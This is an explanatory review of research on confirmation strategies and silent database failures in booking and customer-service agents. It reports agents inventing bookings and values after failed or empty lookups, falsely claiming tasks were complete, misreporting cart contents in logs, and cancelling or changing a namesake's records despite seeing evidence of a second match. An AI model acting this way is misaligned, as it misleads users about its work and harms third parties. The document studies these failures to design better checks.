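| Operation | Cost of an error | Expected loss at 5% | Ask if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up free tables | $2 | $0.10 | 50% |
| Create a booking | $60 | $3 | 1.7% |
| Delete a booking that the user cannot get back | $300 | $15 | 0.33% |

A user can correct a mistaken lookup by asking again, so a question beforehand would only add delay. The system can carry out the deletion without asking only if it is more than 99.67% sure. No confidence score described above is reliable enough to establish that, so in practice the system should ask before every such deletion. The question should also identify the record, since the user may have more than one booking.

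The rule depends on calibration. If a system estimates a 1% chance of a wrong booking when the true chance is 10%, it calculates an expected loss of $0.60 instead of $6 and skips a question that could have prevented that loss.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule. For each possible question, the agent estimates how good its best action would be after each likely answer, averages the results, and subtracts the value of acting immediately. It asks only if the difference exceeds a penalty for asking. A question therefore has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. For example, asking whether a guest wants internet is pointless if every available hotel has it.

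In one of their tests, the agent had to guess animals, worth 1 point each, and diagnose diseases, worth 10 each. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, this method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. A single threshold cannot suit both tasks, because a wrong diagnosis loses ten times as many points as a wrong animal. Across four kinds of task, including choosing flights and shopping, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers set the question penalty themselves, and they got the probabilities by asking the model, an approach that did so poorly on slots.

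Letting the model decide whether to ask the user is risky. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which ten models asked too few questions, especially late in a conversation, and agents tended to make up missing arguments instead of asking for them.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

An explicit confirmation asks the user to approve a value, as in "Shall I book Friday at 7?" An implicit confirmation mentions the value while asking for something else, as in "For Friday, what time?" The implicit form saves a turn when the value is right, but when it is wrong, the user has to correct something the question didn't ask about.

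In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) studied 120 telephone conversations with two Dutch train timetable systems. One caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, but the system asked what day they wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum. The caller gave a time and repeated "Reuver", but the system's next question gave the destination as Utrecht.

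When an explicit question contained an error, 56.6% of callers' replies included "no" or something similar, and 6.1% included "yes", sometimes because part of the question was right. After a faulty implicit question, only 15.4% included a "no". Callers usually corrected the value, doing so in 92.3% of replies to faulty implicit questions and 72.6% of replies to faulty explicit ones. Correcting an implicit question took more effort, with an average of 7.12 words compared with 3.44 for an explicit one. The sample had only 29 faulty implicit questions. The figures also overstate how reliably people object, because they leave out callers who accepted a wrong result.

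A system that only checks for "no" will miss many corrections. Krahmer and colleagues found that two features of the reply, whether the caller confirmed and how many slots they corrected, were enough to correctly classify 96.10% of exchanges as faulty or not, compared with 68.17% for always guessing "no fault". People had labelled the replies by hand, which avoided speech recognition errors, but a language model should be much better than the systems of 2001 at recognizing that a reply such as "to Reuver" is a correction.

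Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for developers of speech systems, recommends implicit confirmation when confidence is high and tells developers to also consider the consequences of an error. It warns that users may not notice a mistake or may be unsure how to correct it.

A third option is to confirm everything once at the end. *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) found that users preferred this when the system had made no errors, and preferred explicit confirmation when it had. If about 15% of eight-slot bookings contain a mistake and each mistake costs $60, the expected loss is about $9 per booking. Eight separate questions would cost $8, while one summary might cost little more than $1. But the user then has to check eight values at once.

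### Whether users catch the mistake

A question only helps if the user notices the error. In *Identifying Speech Input Errors Through Audio-Only Interaction* (2018), people listening to a computer read back their recognized speech missed more than half of the recognition errors. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, slowed the audio where the recognizer's confidence was low, which helped people detect 12% more errors. That gain is modest, and the method would not help with wrong words that received high confidence scores.

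Users can also believe written records that are wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve people use an agent that operates a web browser. While one participant was ordering food, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another group of twelve people found errors faster with the display but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Showing people more information can therefore increase over-reliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

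Repeated requests for approval can also become routine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its programming agent. This does not show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. More directly, the website Hyrax reports that testers in Anthropic's testing stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts, and customers may check a dinner booking more carefully than programmers check a command. There is little evidence on how often customers catch a wrong slot in a confirmation written by a current language model.

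The decision rule can account for errors that users miss. If users catch a share $r$ of the errors they are asked about, a question is worth asking only when $r \times p \times C > c$. For the booking with a 5% chance of a $60 error, a $1 question is worth asking if users catch more than a third of the errors. If they catch half, the question prevents an expected loss of $1.50. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers did, it prevents $0.41, which is less than it costs. *CAPTURE* (2026) also accounts for user mistakes in a formal model of when to ask, by adding the chance that the user's answer is wrong to the cost of the question.

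Asking too many questions is a problem even when the questions prevent errors. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) reports that restating details and checking assumptions raised task success on MultiWOZ by about 3 to 6%, but with every type of intervention in use, 56% of turns contained one. *Lexical Acquisition during Dialogues through Implicit Confirmation* (Komatani, Ono and colleagues, 2022) reports that repeating the same type of question annoys users. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a participant said of checking an agent's every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Little is known about how many questions customers will answer before they abandon a booking.

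Each unnecessary question also makes the next one less effective if users get into the habit of approving. A system that asks for confirmation before every lookup saves about ten cents each time in the example above, but users may then be less attentive when it asks whether to delete a booking.

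## Database lookups that fail, with and without an error message

A database lookup can fail even when every slot is correct and the user has confirmed the values. The error may be open, such as an error code or a time-out, or hidden, such as records that do not fit the request or an empty list when matching records exist. Capable language models handle open errors much better than hidden ones, but small models often invent hotels and bookings even after an open error.

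### Failures the database reports

Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026), in *When the Database Fails*, tested six small open-weight models on failed lookups. They took the opening messages of recorded conversations from MultiWOZ and Schema-Guided Dialogue and paired each with an artificial database result. In each dataset, 100 messages got an empty result, 100 got records from the wrong domain (such as trains for a hotel search), 100 got a time-out or server error, and 100 got a valid result. After an empty result, the model should say that nothing matched and offer to relax a condition. If the records come from the wrong domain, it should detect the mismatch and check with the user. After an error, it should apologize and ask the user to try again.

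The models answered under three prompts. The Naive prompt included the database result but no instructions for handling it. The Inform prompt added instructions not to make things up and to acknowledge failures. The Guided-Retry prompt had a separate instruction for each value of the result's status field, and banned invented venue names, booking references and confirmation details. For example, if the status was `wrong_domain`, the model had to tell the user that the result seemed to come from the wrong domain and ask them to confirm.

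The table shows the share of MultiWOZ replies that contained invented content, averaged over the six models. The breakdown for Inform comes from the conference poster by Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues.

| Database result | Naive | Inform | Guided-Retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 34.3% | 28% | 26.3% |
| Wrong domain | 47.8% | 30% | 20.8% |
| Error | 39.7% | 25% | 14.2% |
| Valid | 0% | 0% | 0% |

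The paper's headline figures are lower. According to its abstract, models without instructions invented content on 30.5% of "failure turns", and Guided-Retry reduced this to 15.3%. Those figures match an average that includes the valid results, where nothing had failed:

$$\frac{34.3 + 47.8 + 39.7 + 0}{4} \approx 30.5 \qquad \frac{26.3 + 20.8 + 14.2 + 0}{4} \approx 15.3$$

Over the three kinds of failure alone, both rates are a third higher:

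$$\frac{34.3 + 47.8 + 39.7}{3} = 40.6 \qquad \frac{26.3 + 20.8 + 14.2}{3} \approx 20.4$$

Guided-Retry still halves the rate, so the main conclusion holds. But when a lookup fails, a model of this kind without instructions invents something in about two out of five replies, rather than three out of ten. On Schema-Guided Dialogue, the same correction raises the published 20.9% and 12.2% to about 27.7% and 16.3%. It also raises the figures for single models. With Guided-Retry on MultiWOZ, the corrected rate is 7.7% instead of 5.8% for the best model, DeepSeek-R1, and 46.9% instead of 35.2% for the worst, Phi-3. Phi-3 did better with the simpler Inform prompt.

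Without instructions, wrong-domain results caused the most invention, and the paper also calls them the hardest case. Guided-Retry lowered their invention rate by 27 points, and empty results then caused the most invention. On Schema-Guided Dialogue, the invention rate for empty results was higher with Guided-Retry (18%) than with Inform (13%).

The scoring may be partly responsible, because software did it by searching the replies for certain word patterns. Nine people also read 60 of the replies and looked for claims of a booking, a confirmation or a specific result that the database had not returned. Going by the published percentages, they found such a claim in 4 of 21 Naive replies, 2 of 19 Inform replies and none of 20 Guided-Retry replies, which supports the ranking of the prompts. But they found none in the 19 replies to empty results. If the software's rate of roughly 30% were right,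 those replies would contain five or six such claims, and the chance of finding none would be about one in a thousand. The software may have counted offers to widen the search as invented venues.

The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the test covered only the first reply. A model that apologizes properly at first could still invent a booking when the user asks it to try again. Guided-Retry also relies on a status field that identifies the problem. A live database that returned trains for a hotel search would normally mark the lookup as a success, so 20.8% is probably optimistic for wrong-domain results.

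### Failures marked "ok"

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance, and made every lookup fail. They counted a reply as dishonest if it presented a value that the lookup could not support or gave a false reason for withholding one. None of the 172 replies was dishonest when the tool returned an error status. When the tool returned the status "ok" without a usable value, the share of dishonest replies was 45.3% for a redacted value, 23.3% for garbled text, 18.6% for outdated information and 8.1% for an empty result.

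A clear prompt helped in these tests too. When the researchers told the model to begin each answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, the overall share of dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. A prompt that told the model to verify the result but didn't name a failed state reduced it only to 6.54%. Developers apparently overlook this, since Sethi and colleagues found no instruction for a failed tool in the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents. A booking system would need different wording, though, because the OK/FAILED instruction treats every empty result as a failure, and "no Thai restaurants in the north" is often the right answer.

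### Search terms the server does not know

An empty result can mean that nothing matches or that the server did not recognize a search term. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, found that commercial services often return the same response in both cases. They sent these four searches to one database of people and companies:

| Job level | Company size | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
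| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | not given | 160,884 |

All four searches returned HTTP 200, the standard web code for success. The service does not recognize the term `vice_president`, so the second search found nobody. It requires a comma in the company size, so it ignored the hyphenated range in the third search and returned people at companies of every size. The third result is arguably more dangerous than the second, because an empty list at least suggests that something went wrong.

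Whether a service rejects a bad value depends largely on how its developers publish the limits on each field. Some limits appear only in descriptions written for human readers, such as "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." If the schema instead defines a limit in a machine-checkable form, such as a list of permitted values, a pattern or a numeric range, software can enforce it before the search runs.

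To compare the two, the researchers altered valid requests in ways that a language model plausibly might and sent them to services from 27 vendors. For each field, they also sent a correct request and one without the field. If the altered request returned the same records as the request without the field, the service had ignored the field. They scored 219 altered requests and set aside those the service had interpreted correctly despite the change. Of the remaining requests, all 111 that broke a machine-checkable limit produced an error. Of the 61 that broke a limit stated only in prose, 44 failed without an error message.

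This contrast is less surprising given how the requests were checked. They all went through Monid, an intermediary whose software checks each request against the schema. That software raised 110 of the 111 errors, but it cannot enforce a limit that the schema leaves out. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. Their table of results by vendor adds up to 64 silent failures out of 82, not 44 out of 61, perhaps because it includes requests that they later excluded. The shares are similar, at 78% and 72%.

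Li and colleagues examined 2,501 published descriptions of web services and found that 40.1% stated at least one limit in prose that was missing from the schema. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 fields had any limit that software could check, although many fields, such as a person's name, hardly need one.

### Empty answers passed on as fact

The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary questions to answer with such a service. Its department field accepts 18 terms, but the description mentions only one. The field accepts `hr` but not `human_resources`, and `it` but not `security`. In 88 attempts at questions about these and similar departments, the models never chose an accepted term. When the schema listed the terms, they had no failures in 89 attempts. On two other fields, whose terms the prose description listed in full, they failed in 9 of 178 attempts.

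The agent ended 94 complete runs with an empty result. According to a separate model that judged the answers, the agent told the user in 41% of these runs that there were no such people, and in 28% it did so without a caveat. One answer was "There are no people who work in human resources at US companies." In 12% of runs, the agent invented a figure.

Most answers included a caveat, such as that the database might be incomplete. But users know less about the search than the agent does, so a vague caveat gives them little to act on. In 11 runs the agent retried before answering but never found a working term. For computer security staff, agents tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the database lists these staff under `it`. One agent removed the filter and got 42,619,384 records.

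In Heck and colleagues' example, the search for a "high-end" Mexican restaurant can fail in the same way. A system that relays the empty result will tell the user that the city has no such restaurant. The user has no obvious reason to doubt this and will probably settle for something else.

Another service listed no values for its language field, but the models still filled it correctly because they knew standard codes such as `en` and `fr`. A partial list can cause a different error. One car-sales service described the condition of a car as "used or new", although it also accepts `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used ones in all 23 attempts and got 21 plausible results. The searches worked normally, so only a comparison with the user's request could reveal the mistake.

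Results can also be incomplete. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific databases that agents can reach through the ToolUniverse collection of research tools. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases, of which 52 arose in the databases' APIs and 25 in the code that connects them to the agent. The agent generally disclosed explicit errors but often failed to mention that a list might be incomplete. The audit does not show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because it tested faults that a language model had picked out as likely. In a booking system, an incomplete list is particularly risky when it hides a second guest with the same name, because the agent may then change the wrong guest's booking.

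### Checking a count with two more queries

A response like the 160,884 records above contains no sign that it is wrong, so a check has to send further queries. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* presents SilentGuard, which does this automatically. It runs in the harness, the code that carries out an agent's tool calls. Its main check uses the fact that a record either meets a condition or does not. Let $F$ be a filter with conditions $C_1, \dots, C_k$, let $F_{<k}$ be the same filter without the last condition, and let $N$ be the number of records that the server reports. If the server applies its filters correctly, then

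$$N(F) + N(F_{<k} \land \neg C_k) = N(F_{<k}).$$

Suppose there are 40 restaurants in the centre, of which 5 serve Thai food. SilentGuard queries the server for the number of Thai restaurants in the centre, the number of other restaurants there, and the total. A working server returns 5, 35 and 40, which passes the check because 5 + 35 = 40. A server that ignores the food condition returns 40 all three times, which fails because 40 + 40 is not 40. SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition, so a search with three conditions needs six extra queries.

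Some tools do not allow an exact check like this. For those, SilentGuard can learn patterns from earlier correct responses, such as that a price is always positive. A learned pattern may have held by chance, so the system estimates the probability that it will raise a false alarm. For a pattern that held in all $n$ earlier responses, the estimate is

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

This formula, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The estimate is 10% with 8 earlier responses and 1% with 98. For an exact check such as the count identity, SilentGuard sets the estimate to zero.

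When a result fails a check, SilentGuard first sends the same request again. If the new result also fails and the estimate is 1% or less, SilentGuard removes the count before the agent sees the response and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined. If the agent reports an unverified count anyway, SilentGuard rejects the answer, and after two rejections it answers "cannot be determined" itself. If the estimate is above 1%, the agent sees the full result with a warning. In the tests, each learned pattern was based on at most 52 earlier responses, too few for an estimate of 1% or less, so these patterns led only to warnings.

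Hiding the count is important because agents tend to use a number even after a warning. The main test used a catalogue of 400 records whose server mishandled searches without reporting an error. Without protection, seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. A warning reduced this only to 70.1%, while SilentGuard reduced it to 1.7%. When the warning also allowed models to answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2%, but this permission had almost no effect without any evidence of a fault. Sethi and colleagues' status line probably worked so well because their models could see the redacted or garbled value, whereas a wrong count looks the same as a correct one.

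More capable models had the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of runs without protection, more often than the open-weight models on average, and in none with SilentGuard. Warnings cut Sol's rate to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna still gave wrong counts in more than half of runs after a warning.

### What SilentGuard recovers and misses

SilentGuard rarely recovered the right answer in the catalogue test. When a search had a fault, agents answered that the count could not be determined in 95.8% of runs, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Accuracy on searches without a fault stayed at 84.9%. Although the user still can't book a table, "I can't check that right now" is usually a better answer than a false "no tables left".

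Agents recovered much more often when they learned what to fix. In one experiment, agents queried nine public research databases using documentation that had one filter name slightly wrong. Correct answers rose from 3.5% without protection to 69.5% with SilentGuard. Nearly all of this gain came from a simpler check, which rejects filter names that the database does not publish. On most of these databases, the rejection also lists the valid names. Of 15 public research databases, 11 silently accepted at least one plausible error. The worst, ChEMBL, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225 when a filter was misnamed.

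The count identity misses errors that keep the sums consistent. After finalizing the design, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 searches. SilentGuard reduced the number of wrong counts from 132 to 53, but also the number of correct ones from 84 to 41. Many of the remaining errors came from a server that matched word stems instead of exact words. Stem matching moves records from one group to the other without changing the total.

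The identity can also fail when the count is correct. Suppose 2 of the 40 restaurants have no food type on record. Many databases would treat them as neither Thai nor "not Thai", so the sum would be 5 + 33 = 38, and SilentGuard would hide a correct answer.

For booking systems, the most serious gap is in handling unknown search terms. Suppose the user wants somewhere "high-end" in the centre, but the database's term is "expensive". The server may report 0 high-end restaurants and 40 that are not high-end. The two counts add up to the correct total, so the false zero passes the check. In their survey of public databases, the researchers even class a zero for a misspelled value as correct behaviour. Listing the permitted values in the schema, as Li and colleagues recommend, would prevent this error, so a service needs both the list and the check.

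### How "nothing found" becomes a second booking

A false "nothing found" does more damage when it leads the agent to write to the database. In an invented example, a user asks, "Do I already have a table at The House on Friday? If not, please book one for five." The user booked last week, and the database lists the booking as `confirmed`. The agent searches for bookings with the status `active`, gets a success code but no rows, and creates a second booking. Checking the slots in the new request doesn't reveal the error, because the date, time and party size are all correct. The user was unsure about the first booking, so the second confirmation may not look wrong. The restaurant now holds two tables and may charge the user for the empty one. Its staff could notice the repeated name and phone number only if they compared the two bookings.

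Timing can cause duplicates as well. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes an agent whose request to create a record times out and whose follow-up search finds nothing. The request may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded without appearing in the search yet. Resending the request completes the task in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two.

When a request times out, strong models usually search before they try again, but this does not always prevent a duplicate. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, told agents to perform every action exactly once and then made some of their requests time out. Strong models created a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs when the first request had already gone through and a search could show it, but in 56% when the first request was still running. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the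 task as complete.

Li proves that no amount of searching can solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can take. Suppose an agent always completes the task within ten minutes when its first request fails, which means it must send a second request in that time. If the first request instead takes an hour to go through, the agent sees the same thing for the first ten minutes, a time-out and then empty searches. It therefore sends the second request, and both eventually go through. Waiting longer helps only if the agent waits longer than the slowest request can take.

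A better solution is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses if it repeats the request. The service carries out only one request per key. When Li changed the test services so that every write accepted a key, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt.

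A model can also choose the wrong key. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in all 40 cases when the prompt contained no other. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the right one in only 10 of 40 cases. It used the invalid key in 11 cases, which could have created a duplicate, and left the task unresolved in 19. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. Code in the harness can attach the key instead, so the model doesn't have to choose.

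A broader search would have prevented the agent from booking a second table at The House. The agent searched for the user's bookings on Friday with the status `active`. Without that filter, the search would have returned last week's booking. Li, Guo and colleagues advise agents to repeat an empty search without the filter before they conclude that nothing exists. A key would not have prevented the second booking, because the agent was making a new request and would have given it a new key.

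## Changes made to the wrong customer's record

A lookup can also return a real record that belongs to someone else. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search returns only one reservation, FR-5113, but the output includes `total_matches: 2`, meaning that two reservations matched. If the agent cancels FR-5113, it may be cancelling a different Sophia Silva's flight. The database accepts the change because the name matches and the reservation exists. The user reads that Sophia Silva's flight is cancelled, as they asked, and the other passenger may not learn of the cancellation until they get to the airport.

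### When an agent may act

Every request relies on claims that the user states or takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that exactly one reservation fits. "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty" states a claim openly. Under the standard that Zhao and colleagues propose, an agent may act only if each claim behind the action meets at least one of these conditions:

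- The agent has seen that the claim is true, for example because a search that lists every match returned one reservation.
- The agent has asked about the claim, and the user has named the record or approved the action as it stands.
- The agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

In symbols, an action $a$ meets the standard if

$$\Pi(u) \subseteq K \cup (Q_a \cap V_a) \cup D_a.$$

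Here $\Pi(u)$ is the set of claims behind the request $u$. Let $\sigma$ be the set of situations that fit everything the agent has seen. $K$ contains the claims that are true in every situation in $\sigma$. $Q_a$ contains the claims the agent has asked about, $V_a$ those the user has decided in favour of the action, and $D_a$ those the agent has disclosed in time.

When the search returns `total_matches: 2`, every situation in $\sigma$ has two matching reservations, so the claim that only one fits is false and the agent has to ask which one the user means. If the search returns only the first match and no count, $\sigma$ includes situations with one matching reservation and situations with two. The standard then requires the agent to ask every time, even when the user's reservation is the only match.

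This rule is stricter than the cost rule, which weighs the cost of a question against the expected cost of a mistake. In the earlier example, a wrong deletion costs $300 and a question costs $1. If one request in 1,000 involves two people with the same name and the agent picks the wrong one half the time, the expected loss is $300 × 0.0005 = $0.15, so the cost rule would have the agent act without asking. The two rules mostly agree if the search result includes the number of matching records. With two matches, the expected loss is about $150 and both rules require a question, while with one match both allow the agent to act. Without that number, the cost rule saves the user time by risking the booking of a stranger who has not agreed to the risk.

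The condition about disclosure has a similar weakness, because the agent tells only the user, who may have left the conversation, and not the other customer whose flight it cancelled.

### Why caution cannot replace a better lookup

Suppose one reservation fits in situation $w$ and two fit in situation $w'$, but every lookup available to the agent returns the same results in both. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can act less often in $w'$ than in $w$ before it asks its first question. The agent chooses each move based on what it has seen so far, which is the same in both situations. It is therefore equally likely to make any given move in either one, and the next lookup again returns the same result. Li's proof about timed-out requests uses the same idea.

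If the lookups differ slightly between the two situations, the probabilities of acting can differ slightly too:

$$|\alpha_w - \alpha_{w'}| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_w, P_{w'}).$$

Here $\alpha_w$ is the probability that the agent acts before asking anything, and $P_w$ is the distribution of its observations and actions up to that point. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of transcripts. If TV is 0.05, an agent that acts before asking in 98% of runs with one reservation must do so in at least 93% of runs with two.

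The same reasoning applies to adding a warning to the prompt or having a second model review each action. If the lookups are identical, either check lowers the cancellation rate by the same number of percentage points in both situations, so it stops as many harmless cancellations as risky ones. The system can tell the two situations apart only by asking the user or running a more informative lookup.

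### One reservation shown, two counted

To see what agents do in practice, the researchers wrote 16 requests across 14 domains, each naming a record in a small artificial database. The agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record by its number, and one irreversible action. Its system prompt stated only its role, such as travel assistant. The researchers varied what the search returned and ran each agent 80 times per condition, five times for each request. They tested 36 earlier agents from many vendors and, in selected conditions, three of the newest Claude and GPT models. The table shows how often the agents carried out the action:

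| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| First of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| First of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| First of two, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| First of two, with a count | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
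| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When there are two matches, any action counts against the agent, even though a guess would be right about half the time. The 80% figure for a single match averages agents with very different results. Mistral Large 3, for example, acted on only 8% of these clear requests.

Most earlier agents correctly counted the matching records but acted anyway. When asked how many records matched, Qwen3 Coder Next correctly answered two in 99% of runs, but it still carried out the action in 95% of runs with the same search result. Several agents mentioned the count in their written reasoning just before acting.

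Agents that opened the other record usually stopped without acting. Earlier agents acted in 8.4% of the 855 runs in which they had opened it and in 73.9% of the 2,025 in which they had not. Part of this difference may arise because careful agents are more likely to open records, but it was still 48 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same agent on the same request. More reasoning also helped. When gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the other record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%. At high effort, it still acted in 96% of runs when only one record matched.

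Agents outside this test also tend to stop after the first part of a result. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined logs from software that connects coding agents to their tools and found no case of an agent requesting the rest of a shortened result. That finding did not hold in two other collections of logs.

The newest models opened the other record whenever the search results included the number of matches. Claude Opus 5.5 then listed both reservations with their routes, dates and fares and asked which one to cancel. But when the results gave no sign of a second record, these models went ahead almost as often as when only one record matched. This is largely the fault of the lookup tool, which didn't return every match but had the same description as a tool that does. With a note that other records might match, the models asked the user in most runs, including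 most runs where only one reservation existed.

Listing both matches prevents fewer mistakes when the request is longer. In one variation, the user asked for an action on a clearly identified record and then for the same action on the ambiguous one. Although the search listed both matches, 29 of the 36 earlier agents acted on the ambiguous part in at least a third of runs. In 87% of the runs where an agent did so, it applied the action to both matching records, which in the flight example would cancel both passengers' reservations.

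### When the user says the folder is empty

A count worked much better when it contradicted the user's description of the record itself. In another 16 tasks, the user asked for an action on a record and said that nothing depended on it, as with the "empty" folder. The record was either empty or had one item, which the search counted or listed. The table covers only agents that acted in at least 80% of clear cases, which left 18 agents for the matching-record tasks and 27 for the empty-record tasks. The "extra record" in the table is the other match or the item in the folder.

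| Request | No extra record | Extra record counted | Extra record listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the reservation | 97% | 65% | 24% |
| Cancel the reservation; "there is only one" | 98% | 78% | 33% |
| Delete the folder | 83% | 67% | 69% |
| Delete the folder; "it is empty" | 95% | 28% | 29% |

When the user said that the folder was empty, agents treated this as something to check, and they stopped about as often after seeing `item_count: 1` as after seeing the item itself. When the user said that there was only one reservation, agents acted more often, despite a count of two. In the extreme case of GLM-4.7, this assurance raised the share of runs in which it acted from 9% to 95% and lowered the share in which it opened the other record from 79% to 5%.

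The researchers suggest that earlier agents check a claim against the record they are about to change, but accept a claim about any other record unless they can see that record. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They had predicted that the empty-record tasks would repeat the earlier pattern, and two of their six predictions failed for that reason. The tasks also differ in other ways. Deleting a folder that isn't empty conflicts with what the user said, whereas cancelling one of two reservations may be right. Moving the count onto the reservation record, as in the folder task, made little difference.

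A customer who says "I only have one booking" may believe it, but has no way of knowing about a stranger with the same name. The newest models did not rely on this assurance. They opened both records in every run and made no changes.

### Warnings, gates and an undo tool

One possible remedy is to tell the agent in the system prompt not to choose for the user. The researchers added an instruction to report the problem and ask the user when several records fit, when none fits, or when a record contradicts the user. When one match was shown but two were counted, the share of cases in which the earlier agents acted fell from 54% to 9% with this instruction.

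Much of that improvement came from agents that stopped doing the task. Sixteen of the 36 acted on no more than a quarter of clear requests. Only seven became selective, meaning that they still acted on at least 80% of clear requests but did so much less often when a count revealed another match. When the search hid the other match completely, the instruction made most agents more cautious but could not make them selective. Each agent's rate of acting when there were two matches was within nine percentage points of its rate when there was one, as the proof implies.

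Code that blocks uncertain actions has a similar drawback. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing one of several people called Alex. The models always picked the right tool but acted on the wrong record in 24% to 26% of runs. Adding either of two gates that allowed an action only when the target was clear reduced this to zero, but the share of completed tasks fell from about 74% to 32% with one gate and 26% with the other.

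The figure for agents without a gate probably overstates how often errors would occur in ordinary use, because those agents had to act. Nearly a third of their errors came from five tasks in which the target could not be identified and the only correct response was to ask a question. The gates might perform better in a conversation, because in these tests a run ended when the agent asked a question and nobody answered. Even so, the better gate blocked action in 60% of runs although the available information identified the right record.

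Making the action reversible did not solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a tool that could restore whatever they had changed. Agents that had previously held back acted more often, which the standard allows if they also tell the user about the other match. But of the 12 agents that acted despite a count of two, 11 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Some agents disclosed the problem only after taking an action that could not be undone. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in its final message in 63% of the runs in which it took such an action.

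### Two customers with the same name and zip code

Zhao and colleagues then tested the problem in full conversations, using an existing benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an online shop. The benchmark's customer lookup takes a name and zip code and returns the first match. No two of the shop's 500 customers shared both, so the original benchmark could not reveal the fault.

The researchers took 87 tasks in which the customer gave a zip code but no email address, and added a namesake to each. The namesake had the same name, city and zip code but a different street, email address and account number, and none of the orders that the real customer was asking about. Thirteen earlier agents handled every task, which gave 1,131 conversations per condition. Another model, DeepSeek V3.2, played the customer. In the main comparison, it knew the customer's street and gave it if asked:

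| Lookup | Wrong account changed | Namesake's data leaked | Namesake's street named | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No namesake | – | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match, namesake stored first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| First match, namesake stored second | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 65.0% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, house number partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
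| Street check | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% |

An agent changed the wrong account if it altered the namesake's records or used their payment method. It leaked data if it told the customer something that appeared only in the namesake's profile or orders, such as an email address. The street-name column covers only the 79 tasks in which the street name would have been new to the customer.

With the original lookup, the result depended entirely on which customer the database stored first. When the namesake was stored first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. In about 70% of these cases, the agent had not questioned the account before changing it. One agent told the customer "I found your account, Yara" and cancelled an order in the other Yara's account. The greeting could not alert the customer because both accounts had the same name. In most of the remaining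 conversations, the agent changed nothing in the namesake's account but failed to complete the task, probably because that account did not contain the orders it needed.

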